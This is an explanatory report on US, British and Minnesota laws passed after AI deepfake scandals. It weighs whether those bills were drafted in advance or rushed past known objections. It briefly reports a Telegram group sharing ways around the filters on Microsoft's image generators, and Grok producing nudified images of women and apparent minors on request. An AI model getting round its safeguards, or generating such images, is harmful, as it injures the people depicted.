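# Laws passed after AI deepfake scandals: were they prepared or rushed?

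## The scandals and the laws that followed

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The word dates from 2017, and most early deepfakes were pornographic. Durbin and Graham (2024), in *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, a summary of a bill the two US senators sponsored, cited a 2019 finding that 96 percent of deepfake videos were pornography made without the consent of the people shown. Making a deepfake used to take some skill, but by 2023 a teenager could make one with a nudification tool, software that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or near-nude image.

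Such a picture is one kind of non-consensual intimate image, which is a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person, real or fake, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. When the scandals began, nearly every US state banned the real ones, as Robertson (2024) reported in The Verge article *Lawmakers propose anti-nonconsensual AI porn bill after Taylor Swift controversy*. Far fewer states had a law on fakes, and no federal criminal statute directly banned either kind. In 2022, Congress had given victims a civil right of action over real images, which lets them sue for money or a court order without waiting for a prosecutor.

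Since then, lawmakers in the United States, Britain, South Korea and elsewhere have responded to repeated scandals with new bills. When accused of haste, supporters tend to say the bills were already drafted and lacked only the votes. Critics say legislators knew about faults in some of these laws when they passed them, which can be true even of a law drafted well in advance.

### Westfield and Aledo, autumn 2023

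In October 2023, tenth-grade girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey told administrators that boys in their class had made fake nudes of them. Singer (2024) gave the fullest account in the New York Times article *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools*. According to one family's lawsuit, a boy asked to follow a 15-year-old classmate's private Instagram account over the summer, and once she accepted, he copied photos of her and several other girls, ran them through an AI app and shared the results in a Snapchat group.

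The number of girls he targeted remains unclear. Johnson (2023), in *Call for action at Westfield High School*, put it at at least 30. Yané (2023), in *Officials*, reported seven identified victims, one of whom, Francesca Mani, then 14, estimated "possibly over 30". Seven, the number identified, is the safer figure. Mani said the school called the girls to the office by reading their names over the intercom. Administrators told her mother, Dorota, that they had suspended the boy for a day or two. Mother and daughter began pressing school districts, state lawmakers and Congress for rules on explicit deepfakes. By early December, when Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report on their campaign, officials near Seattle were investigating a similar case. When a detective asked why the school had not gone to the police, an assistant principal there asked what she was supposed to report.

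The case in Aledo, Texas, came to light on 2 October 2023, when 14-year-old Elliston Berry woke to messages from a friend. A fellow student had made fake nudes from ordinary social media photos, opened Snapchat accounts and sent the pictures to schoolmates who accepted requests to connect. Within a day, images of nine girls were circulating at the school, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, began writing to politicians in December, and Senator Ted Cruz's office answered in April 2024.

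The family could not get the pictures taken down. Berry (2024), in *Testimony of Ms. Elliston Berry*, told a Senate hearing that it took eight and a half months to get them off Snapchat, which points to the middle of June 2024. Cruz and McAdams say Snapchat acted only after Cruz had his staff contact the company. Cruz introduced the first TAKE IT DOWN bill on 18 June, according to GovInfo (2024), the federal government's document service. The resulting law clearly reflects the delay in Aledo. It combines a criminal ban with a notice and removal rule, which requires a platform to take material down within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Cruz told The Texas Tribune that victims should not need a senator to call the company for them, and he called Berry "the impetus for this bill". Mani also campaigned for it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort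 to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked* lists the two girls among the bill's leading advocates.

### The Taylor Swift images, January 2024

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, formerly Twitter. One post reportedly drew 47 million views before it came down. On 27 January, X blocked searches for Swift's name and restored them two days later. Graphika, a firm that studies disinformation, traced the deepfakes to a community on the message board 4chan. Members of a Telegram group had also been trading ways around the filters on Microsoft's image generators, and Microsoft changed its Designer tool afterwards.

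The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called the images alarming and urged Congress to legislate. On 30 January four senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would extend the 2022 right to sue to cover fakes. The sponsors' summary mentions Swift. The bill calls a fake intimate image of an identifiable person a "digital forgery", but the definition of that term varies between texts. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a digital forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole, while the DEFIANCE sponsors' summary requires only that the image "falsely appear to be authentic".

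The Swift images differed from earlier cases mainly in the victim's fame. The girls in Westfield had suffered the same kind of abuse three months earlier and had been asking Congress for a law ever since.

### The Grok images, December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it has an account on X, which Musk also owns. Users could undress a woman by replying to her photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture where she and anyone else could see it. Cases surfaced in May 2025. By late December the practice had become a craze, and some users went on to ask for sexual poses, or for blood and bruises.

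One 24-hour analysis, from 5 to 6 January 2026, estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five biggest deepfake sites combined. In a separate sample of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December, about 2 percent, or some 400, appeared to show people aged 18 or under.

The hourly rate indicates scale, but it is a poor measure of crime because it includes suggestive pictures as well as nude ones. US federal law on intimate images covers, roughly, bare genitals, bare female breasts and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini usually falls outside it. Canadian MPs found the same gap in their own criminal bill in spring 2026 and amended it to cover "nearly nude" images.

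On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, though anyone could still use an edit button on X or the separate Grok app. On 14 January xAI said that X users would no longer be able to put real people into revealing clothing, but journalists found that verified users still could. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access after the company made promises or added safeguards, the Philippines within a week and Indonesia last, on 1 February. None of them had waited for a new law to block Grok, and the Philippine ministry relied on laws from 2009 and 2012.

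The US TAKE IT DOWN Act was already law, but only its criminal ban was in force at the height of the Grok affair. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the ban took effect on signature in May 2025 and that platforms had a further year to set up their removal process. The Act therefore did not yet require X to remove content within 48 hours. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act for the second time on 13 January. A day earlier, the British government had said it would bring into force an offence that Parliament had enacted the previous summer.

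### How long each law took

The table compares these laws with two responses to election deepfakes: a pair of California statutes and a robocall ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

| Law or ruling | Triggering event | First bill or proposal | Passage | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act (US) | Swift images, January 2024 | 30 January 2024 | Senate only: 23 July 2024 and 13 January 2026 | Not law | Event to bill: about a week. No law after 34 months |
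| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Aledo images, 2 October 2023 | 18 June 2024 | Congress 28 April 2025; signed 19 May 2025 | Criminal ban 19 May 2025; platform duty 19 May 2026 | Event to bill: 8½ months. Event to signature: 19½ months |
| Minnesota ban on nudification tools | One man's abuse of about 80 women | 26 February 2025 | Senate 29 April 2026; signed 7 May 2026 | 1 August 2026 | Bill to signature: 14 months |
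| British offence of creating intimate deepfakes | Grok images, for its start but not its passage | September 2024 | June 2025 | February 2026 | Passed about six months before the event; in force about a month after |
| South Korea's deepfake amendments | Telegram deepfakes of students and others, August 2024 | Amended an offence from 2020 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Event to passage: about a month |
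| FCC robocall ruling (US) | Fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, January 2024 | Inquiry, November 2023 | February 2024 | At once | Event to ruling: under three weeks |
| California election deepfake laws | Altered Kamala Harris video, July 2024 | February 2024 | September 2024 | One at once, one in January 2025 | Event to signature: under two months |

The official legislative history at the end of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives the dates of both congressional votes and the signature. For the first DEFIANCE bill, GovInfo (2024) lists a Senate voice vote on 23 July 2024. The bill reached the House a day later and stayed there. Bills that haven't been enacted expire when a Congress ends, so both bills had to be reintroduced in 2025. The Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, January 13, 2026* (2026) confirms the second DEFIANCE vote. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol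 to push for House vote* reports that the House had still not acted on the bill as of 17 November 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The Minnesota Legislature's official text (2026) gives the law's August start date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Minnesota signed Act prohibiting access to nudification technology* (2026) covers the earlier steps.

The column of triggering events involves more judgment. Cruz named Berry as the impetus and the DEFIANCE sponsors cited Swift, so those two are fairly secure. In Minnesota, state senator Erin Maye Quade took up the bill after meeting several of the 80 women, according to Ingstad Media's *Governor Walz Signs Nudification Technology Ban into Law*. A single "time between" figure can also mislead. In Britain, Parliament had passed the offence before the scandal that hurried it into force, and California's bills were already five months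 old when the Harris video appeared.

### Policy windows

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by John Kingdon, gives a standard account in political science of why a bill can sit for years and then pass in weeks. Drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently in government. Specialists keep refining proposals whether or not anyone in power is interested. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a policy window, a short period when legislators are willing to pass something they had left alone. Advocates who have a proposal ready present it as a solution to the current problem, and they have to act quickly because attention moves on.

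In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event had more effect on policy where an organised group of experts already existed to make use of it.

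The Swift images fit that definition well, but the Aledo case does not, because for months hardly anyone in Washington knew about it. Cruz's office answered McAdams in April 2024, four months after she first wrote and after the Swift affair. Nobody has shown that the Swift affair prompted the reply, but Kingdon would expect a local grievance to get a hearing once a famous case had opened the policy window.

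Kingdon's account also explains how a law can be both prepared and rushed. In this report, a law is prepared if its text, or a close ancestor of it, was drafted and examined before the scandal. It is rushed if it passed before legislators had examined serious objections that they knew about. A short window favors people who already have a draft, but it also gives them a reason not to reopen that draft when critics find a fault. A law can also be neither prepared nor rushed, as when legislators start drafting after a scandal and then spend two years on hearings and amendments.

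### Four tests

Four questions can be put to each law.

A bill's date does not by itself show whether a draft existed before the scandal. The DEFIANCE Act appeared within about a week of the Swift images, but it builds on the 2022 statute, so judging whether it was rushed requires checking how much of its final text was already in that statute.

Hearings, committee votes and replies to critics are better evidence that objections were heard than the time a bill took to pass. A bill can wait nineteen months without anyone answering its critics. Near-unanimity also proves little. A voice vote may mean that the sponsors had dealt with every complaint, or that no politician wanted to be seen opposing a bill against fake nudes of schoolgirls.

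Whether legislators repaired known faults is the easiest test to check, because the versions of a bill survive. A committee rewrote the first TAKE IT DOWN bill in July 2024 and the Senate rewrote it again on the floor that December, so anyone can compare the critics' letters with the later texts. A law may pass the test on hearings and still fail this one, because legislators can hear an objection and leave the clause unchanged.

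One test of a law is whether it has held up in court and in use. In the United States, the main legal risk is that a court will find it overbroad, meaning that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully forbid. Its use can be judged by whether prosecutors bring cases, whether platforms remove the right images and leave lawful ones alone, and whether victims benefit. These results are only indirect evidence of whether a law was rushed, since a careless law may go unchallenged for years and a sceptical judge may rule against a careful one. There is also very little evidence yet on the newest laws. Minnesota's ban, for example, covers only claims that arose on or after 1 August 2026.

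## The view that the bills were ready before the scandals

The claim that the drafts existed and only the votes were missing is strongest for the DEFIANCE Act. Its sponsors introduced it within about a week of the Swift images, but that speed is not alarming because they had not started from scratch.

### An amendment to a law from 2022

In March 2022 Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act as part of a large spending law, and section 1309 created the federal right to sue over real intimate images. People can sue in federal court anyone who shares a nude or sexual picture of them without their consent, if that person knew they had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether they had. The plaintiff can claim either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and the judge can order the defendant to stop showing the picture. The law doesn't allow suits over some disclosures,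 such as those made in good faith to the police or on a matter of public concern.

The DEFIANCE Act extends this right to fakes. U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, the version that the Senate passed in January 2026, consists largely of small edits to section 1309, such as striking words, renumbering paragraphs and adding "or intimate digital forgery" after "depiction". The test of knowledge or recklessness, the $150,000 and the exceptions all come from the 2022 law. The bill also gives sexually explicit conduct its own clause, because the 2022 law had mistakenly placed it under a clause about bodily fluids.

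Representative Joseph Morelle had already proposed letting victims of fakes sue. His Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, introduced in May 2023, would also have made sharing the fakes a crime. When DEFIANCE appeared, Robertson noted that members of Congress had proposed many bills on AI and nonconsensual pornography, and that most had yet to pass.

Advocates also helped write the text. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), a statement issued the day the bill was introduced, makes the fullest claim. The association had written an open letter to Congress in June 2023, signed by 60 organisations working on sexual violence and women's rights. According to the statement, the group then worked with victims and senators to write the bill, and this pressure "along with the recent news regarding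 Taylor Swift" moved Congress.

It is unclear how much of the bill had been written before the Swift images. The statement doesn't say when drafting began, the letter only called for action, and an advocacy group has an interest in taking credit. A capable drafter could probably amend a two-year-old statute in a few days. Still, the bill builds on section 1309 closely enough to count as prepared.

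However, a bill introduced before a scandal is not necessarily careful. In January 2024, before the Swift images spread, House members introduced the No AI FRAUD Act, which Robertson described as an extremely broad ban on imitating people without permission. Powerful figures might have used it to sue over political parody. She thought DEFIANCE could raise some of the same questions but was significantly more limited.

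### What the Senate passed in January 2026

The U.S. Congress's text lets the person shown in a fake sue anyone who knowingly made or kept it with intent to share it, shared it, or asked for and received it. In each case the defendant must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the person did not consent. Another clause covers people who make a fake without planning to share it, but the plaintiff must also show that the maker knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it harmed the person shown or was reasonably likely to.

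The clause on receiving forgeries became narrower over time. Durbin and Graham's first summary, in January 2024, listed people who "received" a forgery among those a victim could sue. Their revised summary later that year changed the word to "solicited", and the 2026 text requires both soliciting and receiving. Suppose a classmate posts a fake nude in a boy's Snapchat group. Under the first wording, the boy might have been liable just for receiving a picture that he could tell the girl had not agreed to, but under the final wording he is liable only if he asked for it or passes it on. Somebody had evidently checked the draft for people it should not cover.

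The definition of a forgery is also narrower than the sponsors' summaries suggest. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill requires a fake to be "indistinguishable" from a real picture, and the January 2024 version already had a similar test. A convincing fake counts whatever tool was used to make it, including Photoshop. Labeling the picture as fake doesn't protect the person who made it.

| | 2022 law on real images | DEFIANCE Act, as the Senate passed it |
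|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Sharing | Sharing; for fakes also making, keeping with intent to share, and asking for and receiving |
| Fixed damages | $150,000 | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment |
| Punitive damages | No mention | Allowed |
| Time to sue | Four years, the federal default | Ten years |
| Privacy | Court may protect a plaintiff's pseudonym | Pseudonym, redacted or sealed filings, images kept in the court's custody |

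The fixed sums let a victim recover money without proving her losses, which are difficult to prove when the main harm is fear or humiliation. She can instead claim her actual damages, which include the defendant's profits. To establish the profits, she only has to prove his gross revenue, and he then has to prove his expenses. The claim to profits would matter most against someone who sells fakes. The new damages, time limit and privacy rules would also apply to real images.

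The ten years run from the day the victim reasonably discovers the violation or from her eighteenth birthday, whichever is later. A girl who learns at 14 that a classmate has made a fake of her would therefore have until she turned 28 to sue. While she is under 18, a legal guardian can sue for her. Representative Laurel Lee, the Florida Republican who co-leads the House bill, said the privacy rules were there so that "survivors are not further traumatized simply for seeking justice", according to Mollenkamp, in *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill*.

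### Applying it to the Swift images

If the bill had been law in January 2024, Swift could have sued the people who made the pictures, the users who knowingly posted them on X and anyone who had asked for one and received it, but not the millions who only saw them. A defendant might have argued that an image looked too artificial to pass for a photograph, and the word "indistinguishable" in the bill supports that argument somewhat. Swift's status as a public figure would probably not have helped the defendant much, since the exception for matters of public concern fits news reporting better than fake pornography.

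Finding someone to sue would have been harder. The trail led to 4chan, where users post without registering, and to a Telegram group. A plaintiff in that position can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a company to hand over account records, but the records may be missing, false or in another country. The bill gives her no new way to identify a poster, although according to its findings victims "may not be able to determine who has created the content". The ten-year limit on suing also starts when she discovers the violation, so it includes the time she spends looking for the culprit.

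Swift could have paid for a search for the maker. Most victims could not afford one, and the bill awards legal fees only to those who sue successfully. The bill would work far better for someone who knows who made the images. In the Sexual Violence Prevention Association's statement, a woman using the name Alexis Jones says a man at her gym made fake pornography of her after she refused a date, showed it to other members and later posted it on Instagram. A lawyer told her that suing him was not really possible. Under DEFIANCE she could have sued him, with witnesses and perhaps a claim to the higher sum for harassment. The Westfield girls, who said classmates had made their pictures, were in a similar position, so the bill would probably do more for them than for Swift, whom its sponsors cited.

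The bill protects platforms from victims' lawsuits less clearly than its sponsors suggest. Lee called it "not a cause of action against a tech company" and said it did not change Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what users post. The text allows suits against "any person" and does not exempt companies, so a platform would have to rely on Section 230 and the bill's knowledge requirement. These should cover ordinary hosting of users' posts, but a company whose own chatbot makes the picture would have a weaker argument.

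### Two Senate votes and none in the House

The bill first met open resistance on 12 June 2024, when its sponsors tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected (Axios, 2024). According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks members' positions, she thought the bill was too broad and feared a flood of lawsuits against platforms that were making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes.

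The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had endorsed the bill eight days before Lummis's objection, saying it would have minimal effect on valuable speech. The Senate passed the bill six weeks after the objection, but the House never voted on it, and it expired with that Congress in January 2025. Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who led the House version, later said there had been "real breakthroughs" on it before time ran out.

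Sponsors reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act on 21 May 2025, two days after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. U.S. Congress' *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025* (2025) lists nine Senate sponsors, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and the conservative Republicans Mike Lee and Josh Hawley. Axios (2025) reported that Omny Miranda Martone, who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, expected the bill to pass the Senate "very quickly" and the House a few months later. The bill instead remained in the Senate for nearly eight months.

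The Grok scandal ended that wait. On 13 January 2026 the Senate took the bill from the Judiciary Committee and passed it without amendment, both by unanimous consent, according to The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*. The text was about seven months older than the December craze, and nobody had rewritten it for Grok. This is among the best evidence for the view that scandals win votes for bills that are already written. The same record shows that the bill reached the floor without a committee vote, so its preparation owed more to the 2022 law and to work outside the committee than to formal scrutiny in that Congress.

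House leaders sounded willing at first. Speaker Mike Johnson said "I'm certainly in favor of it", according to Garcia in *AOC’s bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, told Garcia that she had just needed to get a sexually explicit Grok image taken down. On 22 January, Ocasio-Cortez and Lee held a press conference with the media personality Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist. Francesca Mani, the student from Westfield, also attended. Lee said she was very optimistic about getting a committee date and then a floor vote, but the bill got neither.

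On 23 July 2026 Will Steakin of Politico reported in its Playbook newsletter that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible 2028 presidential run. His sources were four unnamed people working closely on the legislation. One of them said the bill had all it needed to become law "except that they don't want her to have this", as quoted in Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, told Politico that the bill was very important and that "we're talking to Laurel about it", but acknowledged that his committee had nothing planned.

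Wheeler reports in *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It* that Johnson had said that week that he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee. As reported, neither reply addresses the alleged motive. Lee spoke of "growing concern" and said such politics should not be a barrier to a vote. DeFrank (2026) reports in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* that Ocasio-Cortez said publicly a week later that the bill was stuck because her name was on it.

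The story is plausible, but people who want the bill passed have a reason to shame whoever is delaying it. It also doesn't easily explain why the House let the 2024 version die, well before the talk of 2028 that Politico described. Lack of time was a reasonable excuse then, because the House had about five months left when the Senate passed the bill, but in 2026 it had almost a year. Johnson's uncertainty about the committee doesn't explain the delay well either, because the Senate's bill has been at the House desk since January and he can bring it to the floor without waiting for Jordan.

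As of 2 December 2026, the House had still not voted on the bill, according to Semblen. The bill has nearly 60 House co-sponsors from both parties. Semblen, whose method leaves most members unclassified, found no current member on record against it. OpenAI is the first AI company to endorse it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to lobby for the bill again. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from a digital rights group, calls the weeks before the House's December break the last chance to pass the bill without starting over.

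### Law already on the books

At first sight, Britain fits the theory better. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published a study of intimate image abuse in July 2022 after a public consultation. It recommended making it a crime to take or share an intimate image without consent, whether or not the offender meant to cause distress. It also recommended that the sharing offence cover altered images. Parliament included a sharing offence along these lines in the Online Safety Act 2023. The offence took effect on 31 January 2024, a day after US senators introduced DEFIANCE.

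The Commission had decided, however, not to recommend making it an offence to create a fake without sharing it. The Conservative government proposed such an offence in April 2024, but its bill fell when the prime minister called an election. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced her own bill that September and kept pressing the new Labour government, and Parliament created the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The offence covers anyone who intentionally creates a fake intimate image of an adult, or asks someone else to, without that adult's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent.

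The British text was ready well before the Grok scandal, and Parliament had debated it for months. Its terms and consent-based model came from the Commission's work, but it went beyond the Commission's advice by criminalising creation. The scandal only affected when the offence took effect. British governments often bring parts of an Act into force later by regulation, and this offence had been on hold since June 2025. Because criminal law is not retroactive, people who made fakes at the height of the Grok craze could not be guilty of it.

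The FCC did not need a new statute to respond to the fake Biden robocall. On 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary two days later. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial under that law. It had been asking for public comment on AI and robocalls since November, and had received some responses before the fake Biden call.

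The 1991 Act, though, restricts calls made without the recipient's consent, whether or not the voice deceives anyone. It does not cover a cloned voice in an online video. In September 2024, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a separate law against falsifying caller ID. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

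### Whether a ready draft is enough

The obvious objection is that the DEFIANCE Act, the bill sponsors produced fastest after the Swift images, is still not law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act started nearly five months later and became law, with the first lady, Melania Trump, as its champion. If readiness decided which bills pass, DEFIANCE would have become law first. In Britain a minister could bring the offence into force by signing regulations, and in the robocall case five commissioners could decide the matter themselves. DEFIANCE needs the Speaker of the House to schedule it, and good drafting gives him no particular reason to do so.

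Early preparation seems to have helped the DEFIANCE Act's design rather than its speed. AI policy groups that hold up the bill as an example mostly praise its narrowness. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, welcomed the January vote because the bill targets those who make and spread the images and so would not discourage lawful speech. Fight for the Future, which is usually wary of internet regulation, presents it as a model of good AI legislation. The Center for Democracy & Technology backed it but did not back the TAKE IT DOWN Act. None of these groups is arguing about when to draft bills, but much of the design they like came from a statute that Congress had already passed, which is a fair argument for doing the work early. The economist Milton Friedman made the general point in 1982 that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already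 lying around.

A bill drafted in advance can miss scandals that its drafters didn't foresee. The Senate passed DEFIANCE unamended during the Grok scandal. The bill kept the 2022 law's focus on nudity and sexual acts, so it would generally not give a right to sue to women whose photos Grok users edited to put them in bikinis.

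## The view that the laws were passed with known faults

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law over the objections of groups that usually side with victims of online abuse or with internet users. Some had backed the DEFIANCE Act. The groups mostly accepted the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban and objected to its notice and removal rule.

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, took eleven months to get the bill through Congress. After a senator blocked one attempt, the Senate approved a rewritten text by unanimous consent in December 2024. Congressional leaders added it to a year-end spending package, which collapsed when Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked it. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again in February. Melania Trump then used her first solo appearance since returning as first lady to urge the House to pass it, according to the Associated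 Press article *Minnesota Considers Blocking ‘Nudify’ Apps That Use AI To Make Explicit Images*. The House did so on 28 April by 409 votes to 2. Thomas Massie, one of the two Republicans who voted against it, called it "a slippery slope, ripe for abuse".

### The criminal ban and the removal rule

The criminal ban is fairly narrow. To convict someone over a digital forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without that adult's consent and either meant to cause harm or caused it. The ban doesn't apply if the forgery is a matter of public concern, or if it shows only what the person had chosen to expose in a public or commercial setting. Making a forgery and keeping it is not a crime under the Act. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

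The removal rule, by contrast, relies on written requests. If a 16-year-old finds a fake nude of herself on a photo-sharing app, she or someone acting for her can send one to the company. A valid request needs a handwritten or electronic signature, her contact details, enough information for the company to find the picture, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. She doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake or say who posted it.

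The company then has until nine on Wednesday to take the picture down, and must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. If a classmate crops the picture and posts it again, the new version is arguably not identical, so she may have to send another request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule and advises companies to number each request so that victims can track it. It puts the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring a hundred could cost a company about $5.3 million. The girl cannot sue the company under the Act.

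### What the critics asked for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned in February 2025 that people would use the rule to remove lawful material. A company has two days to decide on a request to remove, for example, a news photograph of a topless protest. It risks a penalty for wrongly leaving a picture up, but the Act shields it from liability if it wrongly takes one down in good faith. The safest policy is therefore to delete whatever people report, perhaps with an automated filter. The exception for matters of public concern appears in the criminal section but not in the removal section.

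US copyright law has had a similar takedown system since 1998, but it lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice to have it restored, and sue anyone who knowingly made a false claim. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither provision. A defender of the Act could reply that a teenager might be afraid to sign a form that warns of legal penalties, and that her abuser could use a counter-notice to prolong the dispute. These are decent reasons to adapt the copyright safeguards, but they don't explain why the Act has no penalty for knowingly false requests.

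The Center for Democracy & Technology led a coalition that asked Congress to amend the bill, partly because of its possible effect on private messages. The Act exempts email and broadband providers, but its definition of a platform mentions messages, and the FTC lists messaging apps among the services it covers. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the participants can read what they send, so the company cannot look for a reported picture or its copies. The coalition feared that companies would weaken encryption to comply. The wording limits that danger, because companies must remove only the copies they know about and do not have to scan everything. But Congress could have exempted encrypted messages as plainly as it exempted email, and the FTC's reading has made the worry more reasonable than it was in 2025.

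The most awkward critic for the sponsors was the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of intimate image abuse and had campaigned for years to make such abuse a federal crime. It welcomed the idea of a criminal ban but thought the removal rule would fail victims, partly because genuine requests could get lost among many false ones. It also objected to an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves. A man who posts a video of himself having sex with his former girlfriend could argue that the exception protects him. The exception also covers digital forgeries, so someone who inserted himself into a fake might try the same defense.

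The Initiative also expected selective enforcement. Only the FTC can enforce the removal rule, and President Trump had fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. A platform on good terms with the administration might ignore requests, while a hostile one might face an investigation. Trump gave the critics an example that month when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", and said nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, but nothing in the Act would stop a politician from reporting a satirical image or a friendly agency from pursuing the complaint.

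The sponsors replied in their published summary that the bill was narrowly tailored, and pointed to its test of whether a reasonable person would mistake a fake for a real picture. This answers complaints about the criminal ban well, but it hardly addresses false requests or selective enforcement. Supporters could also point out that large technology companies, including Meta, Google and Snap, endorsed a rule they would have to obey. But these companies can afford large moderation teams, and their endorsement did not represent the people whose lawful pictures they might delete.

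The most persuasive reply was the victims' experience. Elliston Berry had waited eight and a half months for Snapchat to act. Taking down a lawful photograph for a week usually does less damage than leaving up a fake nude of a schoolgirl for a week, so a rule that sometimes removes too much may be worth having. That justifies a short deadline, but not the lack of an appeal once the picture is down. The House passed the Senate's text without changing any of the provisions the coalition had complained about.

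### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, targets nudification software. It bars the owner of a website, app or other service from letting anyone use it to nudify a picture, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person shown can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

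Minnesota's bill to ban nudification apps was not written in response to Grok. The draft in Minnesota House of Representatives' *Minnesota House Bill HF1606 Latest Draft* (2025) is dated 29 January 2025, eleven months before Grok's image editing became a craze. RAINN's *Minnesota legislature passes bill to ban nudification apps* credits Molly Kelley, one of about 80 women whose photos a family friend had nudified, with helping to create the bill from early 2025. The bill then sat in a House committee for a year. Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1606*, the official record, shows no committee report until 16 March 2026.

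Lawyers had warned almost from the start that the bill was too broad to survive in court. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University and Wayne Unger of Quinnipiac University both said so to the Associated Press in March 2025. Unger wanted a narrower definition of nudification. Pfefferkorn suggested limiting the ban to images of real children, and said the bill might conflict with Section 230, which shields websites from liability. Senator Erin Maye Quade, the bill's lead author, answered that it regulated conduct, not speech.

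The legislature did revise the draft. Minnesota House of Representatives' *H.F. No. 1606* (2026), the version that left committee that March, contains most of the changes in the final law, Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*.

| | As introduced, February 2025 | As enacted, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate part | Genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast, of either sex |
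| What counts as nudifying | Revealing a part the original did not show, *or* a realistic depiction of an identifiable person | Depicting such a part *and* doing so realistically, for an identifiable person |
| Exemption | None | Tools that require a user's technical skill |
| Civil penalty | At least $500,000 | At most $500,000 |
| Section 230 | Not mentioned | Left unchanged |

Most of these changes narrow the bill and at least partly address the complaints from 2025. The word "or" in the first draft could have made a cartoon unlawful, and a minimum fine of $500,000 for a single use would have been hard to defend. The clause on Section 230 is weaker than it looks, since it leaves a court to decide how much of the ban Section 230 allows.

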